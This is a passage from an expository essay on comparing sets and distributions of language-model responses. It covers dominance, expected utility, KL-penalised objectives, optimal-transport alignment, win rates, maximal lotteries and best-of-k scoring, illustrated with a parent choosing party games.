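Sets with lower averages rank higher. A smaller γ puts more weight on the worst member and so represents more caution. For example, when γ is 5/12, {b, c} averages about 2.58, {a, d} averages 2.75 and {c} averages 3. The parent therefore prefers {b, c} to {a, d}, but would rather risk {a, d} than get c for certain.

With four games, there are only seven different rankings of this kind, and the position of {a, d} is enough to tell them apart. The most cautious is min-max, which ranks {a, d} below {c}. As γ increases, {a, d} moves above {c}, then {b, c}, then {b}, tying with each before passing it. Once {a, d} is above {b}, the ranking is max-min. With six games, there are 19 rankings.

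The scale depends on treating every step down the list alike. In the illustrative scores, a is 4 points above b, but b is only 1 point above c, so a parent who cares about these differences could easily violate translation neutrality. Bossert and Slinko's measure suits people who know only the order of the responses.

Even so, some of these rankings look as if they came from scores. Bossert and Slinko ask when each response can be given a value so that sets rank by the value of their best member plus the value of their worst, with a single response counted twice. This doesn't work for every ranking, but it works for min-max if the values fall steeply enough, for example −1, −3, −9, −27, −81 and −243 for the six games. Then {b} totals −6 and ranks above {a, c} at −10, while {e} totals −162 and ranks above {a, f} at −244.

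It fails for γ = 2/3. That ranking ties {a, d} with {b}, {a, e} with {b, c}, and {b, e} with {c}. The first two ties mean that the gap in value between a and b equals both the gap between b and d and the gap between c and e. The third means that the gap between b and c equals the gap between c and e. So b is as far from c as from d, which would make c and d equally good.

We should be careful about reading numbers like the steep values for min-max as measures of quality. The value of f is far below that of e because the parent fears the worst case, but f may be only slightly worse than e. A similar confusion can arise when people choose between gambles with known odds.

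### Adopting a worst-case or best-case objective

Suppose annotators rank four responses, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. One model might answer with b or c, and another with a or d. A developer who scores each model by its worst possible response will choose the first, and one who scores by the best possible response will choose the second. More comparisons between single responses cannot show which model annotators prefer, because all seven of Bossert and Slinko's rankings put the single responses in the same order. The developer has to ask about sets. With four responses, it is enough to ask how {a, d} compares with {b}, {b, c} and {c}, provided people's answers fit the scale.

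A worst-case objective seems right when a single bad response could do serious harm, as with medical advice. A best-case objective seems harder to defend when the response is chosen at random, because it scores a set by its best response, which the user may never see. It makes more sense when someone can discard the bad responses, but then the choice is no longer random.

A pure worst-case objective also gives a developer no reason to improve any response except the worst. It ties {a, d} with {c, d}, so replacing c with a does not raise a model's ranking. Using the best response as a tie-breaker fixes this but brings back the reversal that Arlegi found. A model that gives only b ranks above one that gives a or c, but the order reverses if testers discover that both models can also produce d. Leximin would still rank the first model higher.

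A more basic difficulty is that language models usually give every possible response at least a tiny probability, so any two models have the same set of possible responses and the same worst one. To use a worst-case objective, a developer has to ignore responses below some probability, or take the worst of a fixed number of samples. Either way, the ranking still depends on probabilities, and item judgements don't determine the cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a million, maximin ranks a model that always gives *e* above a model that gives *f* once in 900,000 draws and *a* the rest of the time.

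## Comparing output distributions when the probabilities are known

A language model writes a response piece by piece, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. A developer who can see these probabilities can multiply those of the pieces in a response to get the probability of the whole response. The probability that a model suggests a particular game is harder to calculate because the model can suggest the same game in many wordings, but a few thousand samples give a good estimate. So nobody has to compare models without knowing the probabilities, as the parent did in the last two sections. Knowing them removes the contradictions between conditions and settles many more comparisons, though a large share of comparisons still depend on how much better one response is than another.

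### First-order stochastic dominance

One output distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every response, it is at least as likely to give that response or a better one, and for at least one response it is more likely to do so. Of the two models trained earlier on the same six scores, the one with β at 0.1 suggests the best game, a, 28% of the time, one of the best two 47% of the time and one of the best three 64% of the time. For the one with β at 1, the figures are 97%, 99% and almost 100%. The second model dominates the first, so for a single draw it is better whatever the scores are, provided they respect the ranking.

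We can see why by building up the average score from the bottom. Start with f's score and, for each step up the ranking, add the size of the step times the probability of getting at least that far. With the illustrative scores,

average = 0 + 1 × P(e or better) + 2 × P(d or better) + 2 × P(c or better) + 1 × P(b or better) + 4 × P(a).

If one distribution dominates another, none of its probabilities in this sum is smaller and at least one is larger, so its average is higher for any positive step sizes. If the two distributions differ and the first does not dominate, at least one of its probabilities is smaller, and making that step large enough relative to the others gives it the lower average. So one distribution dominates another exactly when its average is higher under every set of scores that respects the ranking. *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport*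 (2025) treats this condition on averages as the basis of dominance and the comparison of probabilities as a way to check it.

Dominance does not rank getting b for certain against an even chance of a or f, because the certain option is more likely to give b or better, while the gamble is more likely to give a. With the illustrative scores, b is worth 6 and the gamble averages 5. If a's score rises from 10 to 20, the gamble averages 10 and becomes the better option, although the order of the games has not changed. The two options are equal when a is worth 12, and we can't tell whether a is worth more than that from verdicts that a is better than b, however many we collect.

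If an app draws evenly from a set of games, dominance ranks 1,099 of the 1,953 pairs of sets, or about 56%, while the Kelly rule ranks 315. Conditions based only on the order of the items cannot produce some of these additional rankings. *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance* (Meir, 2018) gives an example that fits the six games. An even draw from {a, d} dominates an even draw from {b, c, e, f}, but this does not follow from the Kelly rule, dominance for sets and responsiveness, even in combination. Meir has to add a condition about repeated items, roughly that a collection improves when its better members appear more often than its worse ones.

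Exact dominance can also be too strict. If one model gives f once in a million draws and another gives it once in two million, the first cannot dominate the second, however much better the rest of its responses are. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) describes ways to tolerate small violations, but warns that a measure of violation does not by itself define an order. Suppose we ignore any shortfall of up to 5 points. Then a model that always scores 0 passes against one that always scores 4, and the second passes against one that always scores 8, but the first fails against the third.

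### Expected utility and mixing

Expected utility ranks distributions by their average score, where the scores (utilities) measure how much better one response is than another. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person must rank distributions this way if their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy an independence condition for mixtures. Continuity rules out responses so good or so bad that no change in the odds could compensate for them. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, stress that completeness is an assumption, not a result.

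To illustrate mixture independence, suppose an app sends 30% of its requests to model R and the rest to either P or Q. If P is better than Q, the app should use P, whatever R is like, because R answers the same requests either way. People who care about risk may disagree. For instance, someone might judge a model by the average score of its worst tenth of responses. They would rank a model that always gives c above one that always gives d. But if the app gives f half the time and uses one of these models for the other half, the worst tenth is all f, so they no longer care which model it uses.

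Unlike independence for sets, this condition gives the added item the same weight on both sides. Adding f to the sets {b} and {a, e} reversed their order, but when f makes up a quarter of each distribution, {b} still ranks higher, by 4.5 to about 4.1.

Kannai and Peleg's argument fails for even draws at the step where their lemma adds a to both sides of {b, c, d} > {d} and concludes that {a, b, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}. With the illustrative scores, the first set averages 6 and the second 6.5, because a has a quarter of the weight in the larger set and half in the smaller. If a is instead mixed in at a quarter on both sides, the averages are 6 and 4.75, which keeps the original order. Expected utility therefore satisfies both mixture independence and the set version of dominance, for any number of responses. Marchant notes in *Decision under complete uncertainty* that even draws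 satisfy set independence when the two sets are the same size, since the new item then gets the same weight in both.

Averaging also avoids some of the stranger results of judging sets only by their best and worst members. Marchant compares a set containing 1 and 1,000,000 with a set containing 0 and the thousand whole numbers from 900,000 to 900,999. The first set's best and worst members are both better than the second's, but if all members of a set are equally likely, the first set averages about 500,000 and the second about 900,000.

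But giving every member of a set even odds causes a problem with near-duplicates. In another of Marchant's examples, {1, 100, 100 − x, 100 + x} averages 75.25 and ranks above {60, 80}, which averages 70, for almost any x. When x is zero, the three good values become one, leaving {1, 100}, which averages only 50.5. The same thing could happen with a list of chatbot responses if two wordings of the same game count as two members. Using the model's actual probabilities avoids the problem, because merging the two wordings adds their probabilities.

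Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016), in *Conditional expected utility criteria for decision making under ignorance or objective ambiguity*, study a more flexible rule. It gives each item a utility and a plausibility, and ranks sets by the average utility of their items, weighted by plausibility. An app works this way if it blocks some of a model's responses and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they sum to one. Adding the same item to two sets can still reverse their order, because the item's share of the total weight depends on what else is in the set.

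### The KL penalty

The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and it means that the usual training objective is not quite an average score. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of response y and π₀(y) is the starting model's, the objective is

average score − (1/β) × sum over y of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The average score is linear in the probabilities, so an even mixture of two models has an average score halfway between theirs. The penalty is not linear, because π(y) also appears inside the logarithm. Suppose that two games both score 10, the starting model gives each half the time, and β is 1. A model that always gives the same game, whichever it is, has a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, so its objective is 9.31. An even mixture of the two such models has no penalty, so its objective is 10. No fixed scores for the two games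 can produce these values, because both games would have to score 9.31, and the mixture would then average 9.31 too. The objective therefore violates mixture independence.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, write the same objective as the average of an adjusted reward, r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)). A response's adjusted reward falls as the model gives it more often. The ocean experiment had a similar effect, but its target was a particular mix of answers the researchers wanted, while the target here is the starting model's output distribution.

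The penalised objective can rank a distribution above one that dominates it. Suppose the starting model gives a and b equally often, their scores are 10 and 6, and β is 0.1. Always giving a dominates every other option, but its penalised score is only 3.07, compared with 8 for the even mixture. The ideal model gives a about 60% of the time. This preference for a mixture can be sensible if the developer doubts the scores. Chittepu and colleagues describe the penalty as protection against over-optimising the reward and damaging the quality of the language. But we can't tell from comparisons of a with b how strong that protection should be.

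A strong penalty can also leave a worse response more likely than a better one. If the starting model gives b ten times as often as a, training with β at 0.1 only reduces the ratio to about 6.7. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proves that, under its method for training on ranked lists, the final probabilities follow the ranking if the penalty is weak enough. The threshold depends on how strongly the starting model favoured the worse responses.

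### Alignment via Optimal Transport

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) turned stochastic dominance into a training objective. It started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO works because inverting the formula for the ideal model gives a response's score as the log-ratio log(π(y)/π₀(y)), apart from a scale and a constant for each prompt. For every pair in the data, DPO pushes the chosen response's log-ratio above the rejected one's.

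Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) replaces this pair-by-pair requirement with one on whole collections. In its unpaired version, the log-ratios of the chosen responses should dominate those of the rejected ones, meaning that they should be higher at every quantile. In its paired version, the margins by which the model favours chosen responses over rejected ones should, across the data, dominate the starting model's margins.

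A strict yes-or-no requirement is hard to train on, so Melnyk and colleagues charge a smooth penalty for each level at which the chosen responses fall short or lead by too little. The total is the cost of an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to match one collection of numbers with another. In one dimension, with a convex penalty, the cheapest matching pairs the smallest number with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The computer only has to sort two lists. In each training step, the unpaired version does the following:

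1. It takes a batch of chosen responses and a batch of rejected ones, possibly to different prompts.
2. It computes a log-ratio for each response.
3. It sorts the two lists separately and matches them in order.
4. It adjusts the model to widen the gaps, with most effect where the chosen response is behind or barely ahead.

Suppose a batch has two prompts. On the first, the chosen response has a log-ratio of 3 and the rejected one 0. On the second, the chosen response has 1 and the rejected one 2, so the model has moved the wrong way. Sorting gives 1 and 3 for the chosen responses and 0 and 2 for the rejected ones. The chosen list is higher by 1 in both positions, so dominance holds despite the error on the second prompt. With the logistic penalty on its plain scale, training still pushes the model in the right direction on that prompt, but only a little over a third as hard as DPO would.

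AOT therefore pools log-ratios for responses in a dataset, across prompts. It does not sample the model's responses to one prompt and compare that output distribution with another. The pooling also relies on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which the annotators never made. In DPO, the constant for each prompt cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, but it does not cancel when AOT matches responses to different prompts.

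The results were nevertheless good for the time. Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on more than 60,000 pairs of responses. They then tested it on AlpacaEval, in which a model answers 805 questions and GPT-4 compares its answers with reference answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 |
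| IPO | 27.7 |
| DPO | 27.4 |
| KTO | 24.9 |
| None (original model) | 17.1 |

AOT did about as well as IPO and KTO, two other methods of training directly on preference data, on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Larger batches raised its AlpacaEval score, as the theory predicts, because sorting more samples represents the two collections more accurately. It is less clear that dominance caused the improvement. AlpacaEval scores individual answers, so it cannot show whether the model's spread of answers to a prompt improved, and the unpaired version scored best even though it discards the information about which responses were paired.

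A later comparison, using a different model and dataset, found a smaller advantage. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports AlpacaEval2 scores of 28.55 for AOT, 27.91 for DPO and 28.66 for another variant of DPO. The same paper uses optimal transport to weight each token, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses it to fit reward models to unreliable judgements. Neither use involves stochastic dominance.

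### Dominance applied to a model's own responses

Chittepu and colleagues do sample the model. They build on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm (the cost), then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. The average can stay below the limit even when a few responses are terrible, so they compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. They still pool the costs across prompts.

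Their constraint does not guarantee dominance, however, because it ignores any levels of the distribution that get worse (reverse violations). It only requires the improvements at the other levels to total at least 10, a threshold they chose. Suppose that every response from the starting model has a cost of 0, while half of the new model's responses have a cost of −30 and half have a cost of 10. Half of the distribution improves by 30, which gives a total of 15, so the new model passes even though half of its responses are now more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires reverse violations to vanish, and say that they typically approach zero by the end of training.

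They also let developers give more weight to the responses with the highest cost scores. In their experiments with a three-billion-parameter model, the cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% for the evenly weighted version of the new method and 97% for a version that counts only the responses with the highest cost scores. GPT-4o-mini also judged which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The evenly weighted version lost to Safe RLHF slightly more often than it won (39.8% against 38.0%), while the version focused on high-cost responses won more often than it lost (28.6% against 24.9%). The results varied considerably across three training runs. The gains seem to come more from concern about bad outcomes, which is a preference about risk, than from dominance itself.

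### When some responses cannot be ranked

Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately, but people may have no settled view of how much of one to trade for the other. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study that compared two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them directly, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people adjusted one programme until the two seemed equally good, and only 12% gave answers implying that they preferred the complete one. Cailloux and Destercke take such reversals as evidence that people often lack a clear preference.

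If some items cannot be ranked, mixture independence can cause problems even when the odds are known. Suppose the parent rates each game for fun and for ease, relative to the current plan at (0, 0). One alternative scores (2, −1), more fun but harder to run, and another scores (−1, 2). The parent does not prefer either alternative to the plan, or the plan to either alternative. An app that suggests each alternative half the time is, on average, half a point better than the plan on both counts. But the party will have only one game, and the parent does not prefer either game to the plan, so it is unclear whether the parent should prefer the app.

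*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that five conditions behind these two lines of thought cannot all hold. In the proof, outcomes are pairs of numbers, and preferences are transitive but may be incomplete.

- **Pareto:** if x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′, then (x, y) is at least as good as (x′, y′).
- **Converse Pareto:** if (x, y) is at least as good as (x′, y′), then x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′.
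- **Unidimensional Expectations:** if the outcomes of a lottery differ in at most one dimension, the lottery is exactly as good as its average outcome.
- **Independence:** for any lottery h and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, lottery f is at least as good as lottery g if and only if f with probability α and h otherwise is at least as good as g with probability α and h otherwise.
- **Negative Dominance:** if lottery f is better than lottery g, some possible outcome of f is better than some possible outcome of g.

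The proof builds the parent's gamble out of changes that nobody would object to.

1. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of (−2, 0) or (2, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, −2) or (0, 2). By Independence, an equal chance of all four is also as good as (0, 0).
2. Improve (−2, 0) to (−2, 2) and (0, −2) to (2, −2). By the two Pareto conditions and Independence, the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
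3. An even chance of (0, 2) or (−2, 2) is as good as (−1, 2), and an even chance of (2, 0) or (2, −2) is as good as (2, −1). So, by Independence, an even chance of (−1, 2) or (2, −1) is better than (0, 0).
4. By Converse Pareto, neither (−1, 2) nor (2, −1) is better than (0, 0), so Negative Dominance is violated.

Converse Pareto is very strong because it forbids any trade-off between fun and ease, but Lederman shows that a much weaker assumption is enough for the proof. The parent only has to be unable to rank two suitable alternatives, one better in each respect, against the current plan. Weaker conditions that allow risk aversion can also replace Unidimensional Expectations. Lederman prefers to give up full Independence, and he constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance.

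A single reward model avoids the conflict by giving every response one score, which makes every pair comparable. But this fixes an exchange rate between fun and ease that the parent may not have. The case for Negative Dominance is also weaker when the same person will use many draws. After a hundred parties, the parent would almost certainly have gained in both fun and ease, and those totals are easy to compare with the totals from a hundred parties under the current plan.

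## Comparing two models by win rate

Average scores depend on how much better one response is than another, and stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked. Win rate avoids both problems. Draw one response from each of two models, P and Q, for the same prompt, and ask which response is better. P's win rate over Q is the probability that P's response is better, with a tie counted as half a win:

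win rate of P over Q = sum over y and z of P(y) × Q(z) × (probability that a person prefers y to z).

P ranks above Q if its win rate is above one half. AlpacaEval, the test in the last section, works similarly but uses reference answers in place of a second model.

### A rule that ranks every pair

If one person has a fixed ranking of the responses, the last factor in the sum is 1 when y is better than z, 0 when it is worse and ½ when they are the same response. The ranking therefore determines every win rate, so comparing distributions by win rate is a lifting rule that needs only item judgements. Economists call it the pairwise comparison extension. It can compare any two distributions. Dominance could not rank b for certain against an even chance of a or f, but under win rate they tie, because b wins only when the gamble gives f, which is half the time. If the chance of a rises to 51%,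 the gamble ranks higher.

The win-rate rule never contradicts stochastic dominance. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) credits this result to Fishburn. If each response in a set is equally likely to be drawn, the rule also satisfies dominance for sets, meaning that adding a response better than everything in a set improves the set. The larger set wins whenever the new response is drawn from it, and otherwise each set is equally likely to win.

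### Nine responses in a circle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with nine responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three models. The first model draws evenly from {2, 4, 9}, the second from {1, 6, 8} and the third from {3, 5, 7}.

| Comparison | Pairs that the first model wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 9} against {1, 6, 8} | 2 beats 1; 4 beats 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
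| {1, 6, 8} against {3, 5, 7} | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
| {3, 5, 7} against {2, 4, 9} | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4; 7 beats 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

Each model beats the next, and the last beats the first. The ranking of the models is therefore not transitive, even though the ranking of the nine responses is consistent. A developer who switches models whenever a challenger wins more than half the time could make three apparent improvements and end up with the original model. If the nine numbers were scores, all three models would average 5.

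There are no cycles with three responses, but four are enough if the odds are uneven. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which *c* for certain beats a 40% chance of *a* and a 60% chance of *d*. That gamble narrowly beats a 60% chance of *b* and a 40% chance of *d*, which beats *c* for certain.

Ties aren't transitive either. With even draws, {b} and {c} both tie with {a, d}, although {b} beats {c}. The same ties led to a contradiction when neutrality was added to dominance and independence. Comparing by win rate avoids that contradiction because the ties don't imply that {b} and {c} are equally good.

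Win rate also violates both kinds of independence. For sets, {b} beats {a, d, e} two times in three, but after f is added to both, {b, f} wins only 44% of the time. As with averages, f has more weight in the smaller set. Equal weights don't solve the problem. Suppose the models drawing from {2, 4, 9} and {1, 6, 8} each start drawing half their answers from {3, 5, 7}. The first model's win rate over the second falls from 5/9 to 35/72, or about 49%, so their order reverses. This can happen because each model's new answers are also compared with the other model's old ones, so the new answers don't cancel out.

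Scoring every model against one fixed opponent removes the cycle. Each response's score is its chance of beating a response drawn from the opponent, and a model's win rate is the average score of its responses. Ranking models by win rate is then ranking them by expected utility, so the ranking is transitive and satisfies mixture independence. But the ranking depends on the opponent. The model that draws from {3, 5, 7} has the highest win rate of the three when the opponent draws from {2, 4, 9} and the lowest when the opponent draws from {1, 6, 8}.

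### Cycles caused by disagreement

Win rates can also form a cycle because people disagree. Suppose one person ranks three responses x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three people then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, which is called a Condorcet cycle. This cycle is between single responses and would disappear if everyone agreed. The nine-response cycle needs only one person, but it appears only when models give a spread of responses.

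A reward model can score the nine responses correctly, but it cannot represent the Condorcet cycle, because x would have to score above y, y above z and z above x. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent each response by a list of numbers instead of a single score. If each response has two numbers, we can draw it as an arrow from a common centre, and three responses whose arrows are evenly spaced around a circle can each beat the next. On test data they built to contain cyclic preferences, their model reproduced those preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

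### A distribution that no other can beat

Even when every response loses to some other response, there may be a distribution over responses whose win rate is at least one half against every other distribution. Such a distribution is called a maximal lottery. Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Fishburn later developed it as a voting rule.

A maximal lottery always exists for a finite set of responses. This follows from a game in which two players each choose a distribution and receive its win rate over the other's. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. The game is the same for both players, so the opponent can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to 1 − v. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most one player can guarantee in such a game equals the lowest limit the other can impose. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half. If both players choose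 maximal lotteries, neither can gain by changing, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Brandl and Brandt work through an example in which 100 delegates compare four budget proposals. Of these delegates, 70 prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C and 55 prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. Against A, it wins

1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 30% + 2/3 × 55% = 50%,

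and it also breaks even against B and C. The fourth proposal, D, gets no probability, and the lottery beats it 82.5% of the time. Each of the other three proposals has a share proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the most because A beats B so heavily, and C is the only proposal that beats A. A reward model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair would score A highest, because A wins the most comparisons overall. Training with no penalty would then always choose A, although 55 delegates prefer C.

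If one response beats every other, the maximal lottery always gives that response, even if only 51% of people prefer it in each comparison. Matching the shares of opinion in a population is a different goal. For one person's ranking of the nine responses, the lottery always gives response 9, the top-ranked one. So the cycle among the three models matters only to someone who has to choose from those three. Even then, a mixture that sends each request to one of the three at random ties with each of them.

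### Training towards the equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback, the method Munos and colleagues introduced, trains a language model towards this equilibrium. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Each training step then works roughly as follows:

1. The current model answers a prompt.
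2. An opponent, which blends the current model with the starting model, answers the same prompt.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the first answer is better.
4. Training uses this probability as a reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique.

Munos and colleagues tested several versions on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. A version trained mostly against the current model beat ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) about 60% of the time, though they warn that the comparison isn't fair because the two methods rely on different learned models. The training itself also mattered a lot. A version trained only against the starting model beat it 94% of the time, while the RLHF model, which wasn't trained to beat the starting model, did so 99% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference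 learning made easy*, likewise find that methods that maximise win rate do worse than theory suggests because they are hard to optimise. In their experiments, optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

A simpler method uses the model as its own opponent. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several responses from the model and reward each one by the share of the others it beats. As in the ocean experiment, the reward for a response depends on the rest of the group. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning algorithm, the average of the models produced during training approaches a maximal lottery. The final model may not, because training can circle around the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds that self-play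 may be unstable, and proposes a more stable version that it applies to language models.

### Tests with three colours

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the ideal solution of Nash learning, without a penalty, is a maximal lottery if indifference counts as half a preference each way. A win rate is then one half plus half the margin between the share of people who prefer one response and the share who prefer the other, so maximising the worst win rate also maximises the worst margin. Ordinary choice data are enough if indifferent annotators choose at random.

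They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons by simulated people. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method.

| Simulated people | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red > green > blue; three rank blue > red > green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
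| Three people whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle | One colour (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first test, three of the five people like blue best, but red wins more comparisons in total (7 to blue's 6) because everyone prefers it to green. Removing green therefore switches RLHF's choice from red to blue, even though nobody has changed their mind about either colour. It does not change self-play's choice.

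The results match the theory, but the tests were easy. The model had only three possible answers, and a tenth of each self-play batch was an even mix of the three colours. Self-play also used the exact percentages from the data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. With open-ended text, the model has to find good responses itself, and many of them will be near-copies of one another. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however similar they are.

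### How often and how much

The main argument for win rate is that it minimises the chance of regret. Suppose a parent who chooses P over Q regrets it if Q would have suggested a better game. Brandl and Brandt point out that choosing the model with the higher win rate makes regret less likely. The argument doesn't require anyone to say how much better one game is than another.

But win rate counts every regret equally. A model that gives b 60% of the time and f 40% of the time beats one that always gives c, even though its average illustrative score is 3.6, compared with 5 for the other. If f were dangerous medical advice, few people would choose the first model. Win rate and average score can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues consider responses with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Always giving the middle one averages 0.69,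 while giving the worst two-thirds of the time and the best one-third of the time averages 0.73. The first option still wins 50.5% of the time, because a win probability cannot go above 1, however large the gap in scores.

Zhang and Ranganath defend a broader family of win rates, proving that only these satisfy two conditions. First, when each model always gives one response, a model's evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer its response. Second, when the model, its opponent or the set of prompts is a mixture, the evaluation must be the average of the evaluations for each part, weighted as in the mixture. But a developer can still transform each preference probability before averaging. If Bradley-Terry holds, converting the probabilities to log-odds gives the model's average score, up to a constant. So the theorem doesn't determine how much a 99% preference should count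 compared with a 60% one.

Brandl and Brandt defend win-rate comparisons with a theorem about combining individual preferences over distributions into a collective one. They require the method to treat everyone alike, respect unanimous preferences and ignore unavailable options. With at least four options, and under some technical conditions, they prove that this is possible only if each individual compares distributions by win rate. They acknowledge that this leaves no room for how strongly individuals feel. Someone who thinks strength of feeling matters could take the theorem as a reason to give up one of the requirements for combining preferences.

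A common objection to cyclic preferences is that a person who has them could be led to pay for a series of exchanges and end up where they started. Brandl and Brandt reply that someone who can choose any mixture of the options would pick an unbeaten mixture and have no reason to exchange it. This reply works for a developer who can mix models freely, but not for one who must pick a single model from the circle of three.

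Variety alone also does not raise a model's win rate. In the ocean example, where all five answers tie on correctness, a model that always answers "Pacific" has a win rate of exactly one half against a model that names each ocean equally often, and both are maximal lotteries.

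## Offering several responses for the user to choose from

A win rate between two models compares one sampled response from each, so a model's ability to give a different response next time doesn't raise its win rate. An app that lists several responses and lets the user pick one can benefit from variety, but only if the developer is unsure which response the user will want.

### One known ranking

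Suppose a parent has a fixed ranking of games, picks one from a list, and cares only about the game they end up with. They will then rank lists by the best game on each. Economists call this rule the indirect-utility criterion. Once a list includes the parent's favourite game, adding others doesn't change the list's rank, so variety has no value.

The rule satisfies half of dominance, since adding a game better than everything on the list improves the list. The other half, that adding a game worse than everything on the list makes the list worse, fails because the parent can ignore f, so {a, f} is as good as {a}. Independence holds because adding the same game to two lists can make them tie but cannot reverse their order. The Kannai-Peleg theorem is not a problem here, because someone who picks from the list has no reason to accept the half of dominance that fails. That half becomes reasonable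 if the choice is unreliable. A parent who skims the list might choose f by mistake, and so might an automatic checker that sometimes misjudges responses.

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik report the economist David Kreps's test for the best-member rule. Whenever S is at least as good as T, the union of S and T must be exactly as good as S. A complete and transitive ranking of sets passes this test if and only if it is the best-member rule for some ranking of the items. A developer could therefore check whether someone ranks lists this way by asking only about lists. For example, someone who ranks {a} above {b} but {a, b} above {a} fails the test.

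### Scoring the best of k attempts

Developers apply the best-member rule when they score a model by the best of k responses. For tasks with a right answer, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k. When s is 0.3, that chance is 30% with one attempt, 51% with two, 66% with three and 76% with four.

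GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training for the best of k does not by itself require varied responses. If there is one known reward function, a model that always gives the top-scoring response is optimal for every k. Varied attempts still often help on mathematics problems, even when only one answer is right, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem cannot identify that answer in advance. Trying different approaches is then a sensible hedge.

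### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and pick one item from it later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as each of its subsets, but allowed two sets combined to be better than either alone, which the best-member rule forbids. His theorem also requires that if adding a set T to a set S brings no gain, then adding T to any larger set that contains S brings no gain either.

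For a finite number of items, a complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies these conditions exactly when it can be written in the form

value of S = sum over states of (probability of the state) × (highest score of any item in S in that state).

A state could be a type of user, the parent's mood on Saturday or the weather, and the states together cover everything that might change which response is best. A set's value is the value of its best response in each state, averaged over the states according to their probabilities.

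Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik stress how weak the conditions are. If no two sets tie, the second condition never applies, so any ranking that puts every set above its own subsets fits the formula. That includes some odd ones, such as

{a, b, c} > {b, c} > {a, c} > {a, b} > {a} > {b} > {c}.

This ranking is impossible if the only uncertainty is whether each game will be available and the games drop out independently. One of the three games must be the most valuable when available. Adding that game to two other sets multiplies the contribution of each set by the chance that the added game is unavailable, so it cannot reverse their order. But in this ranking, adding any one of the three games to each of the other two reverses their order.

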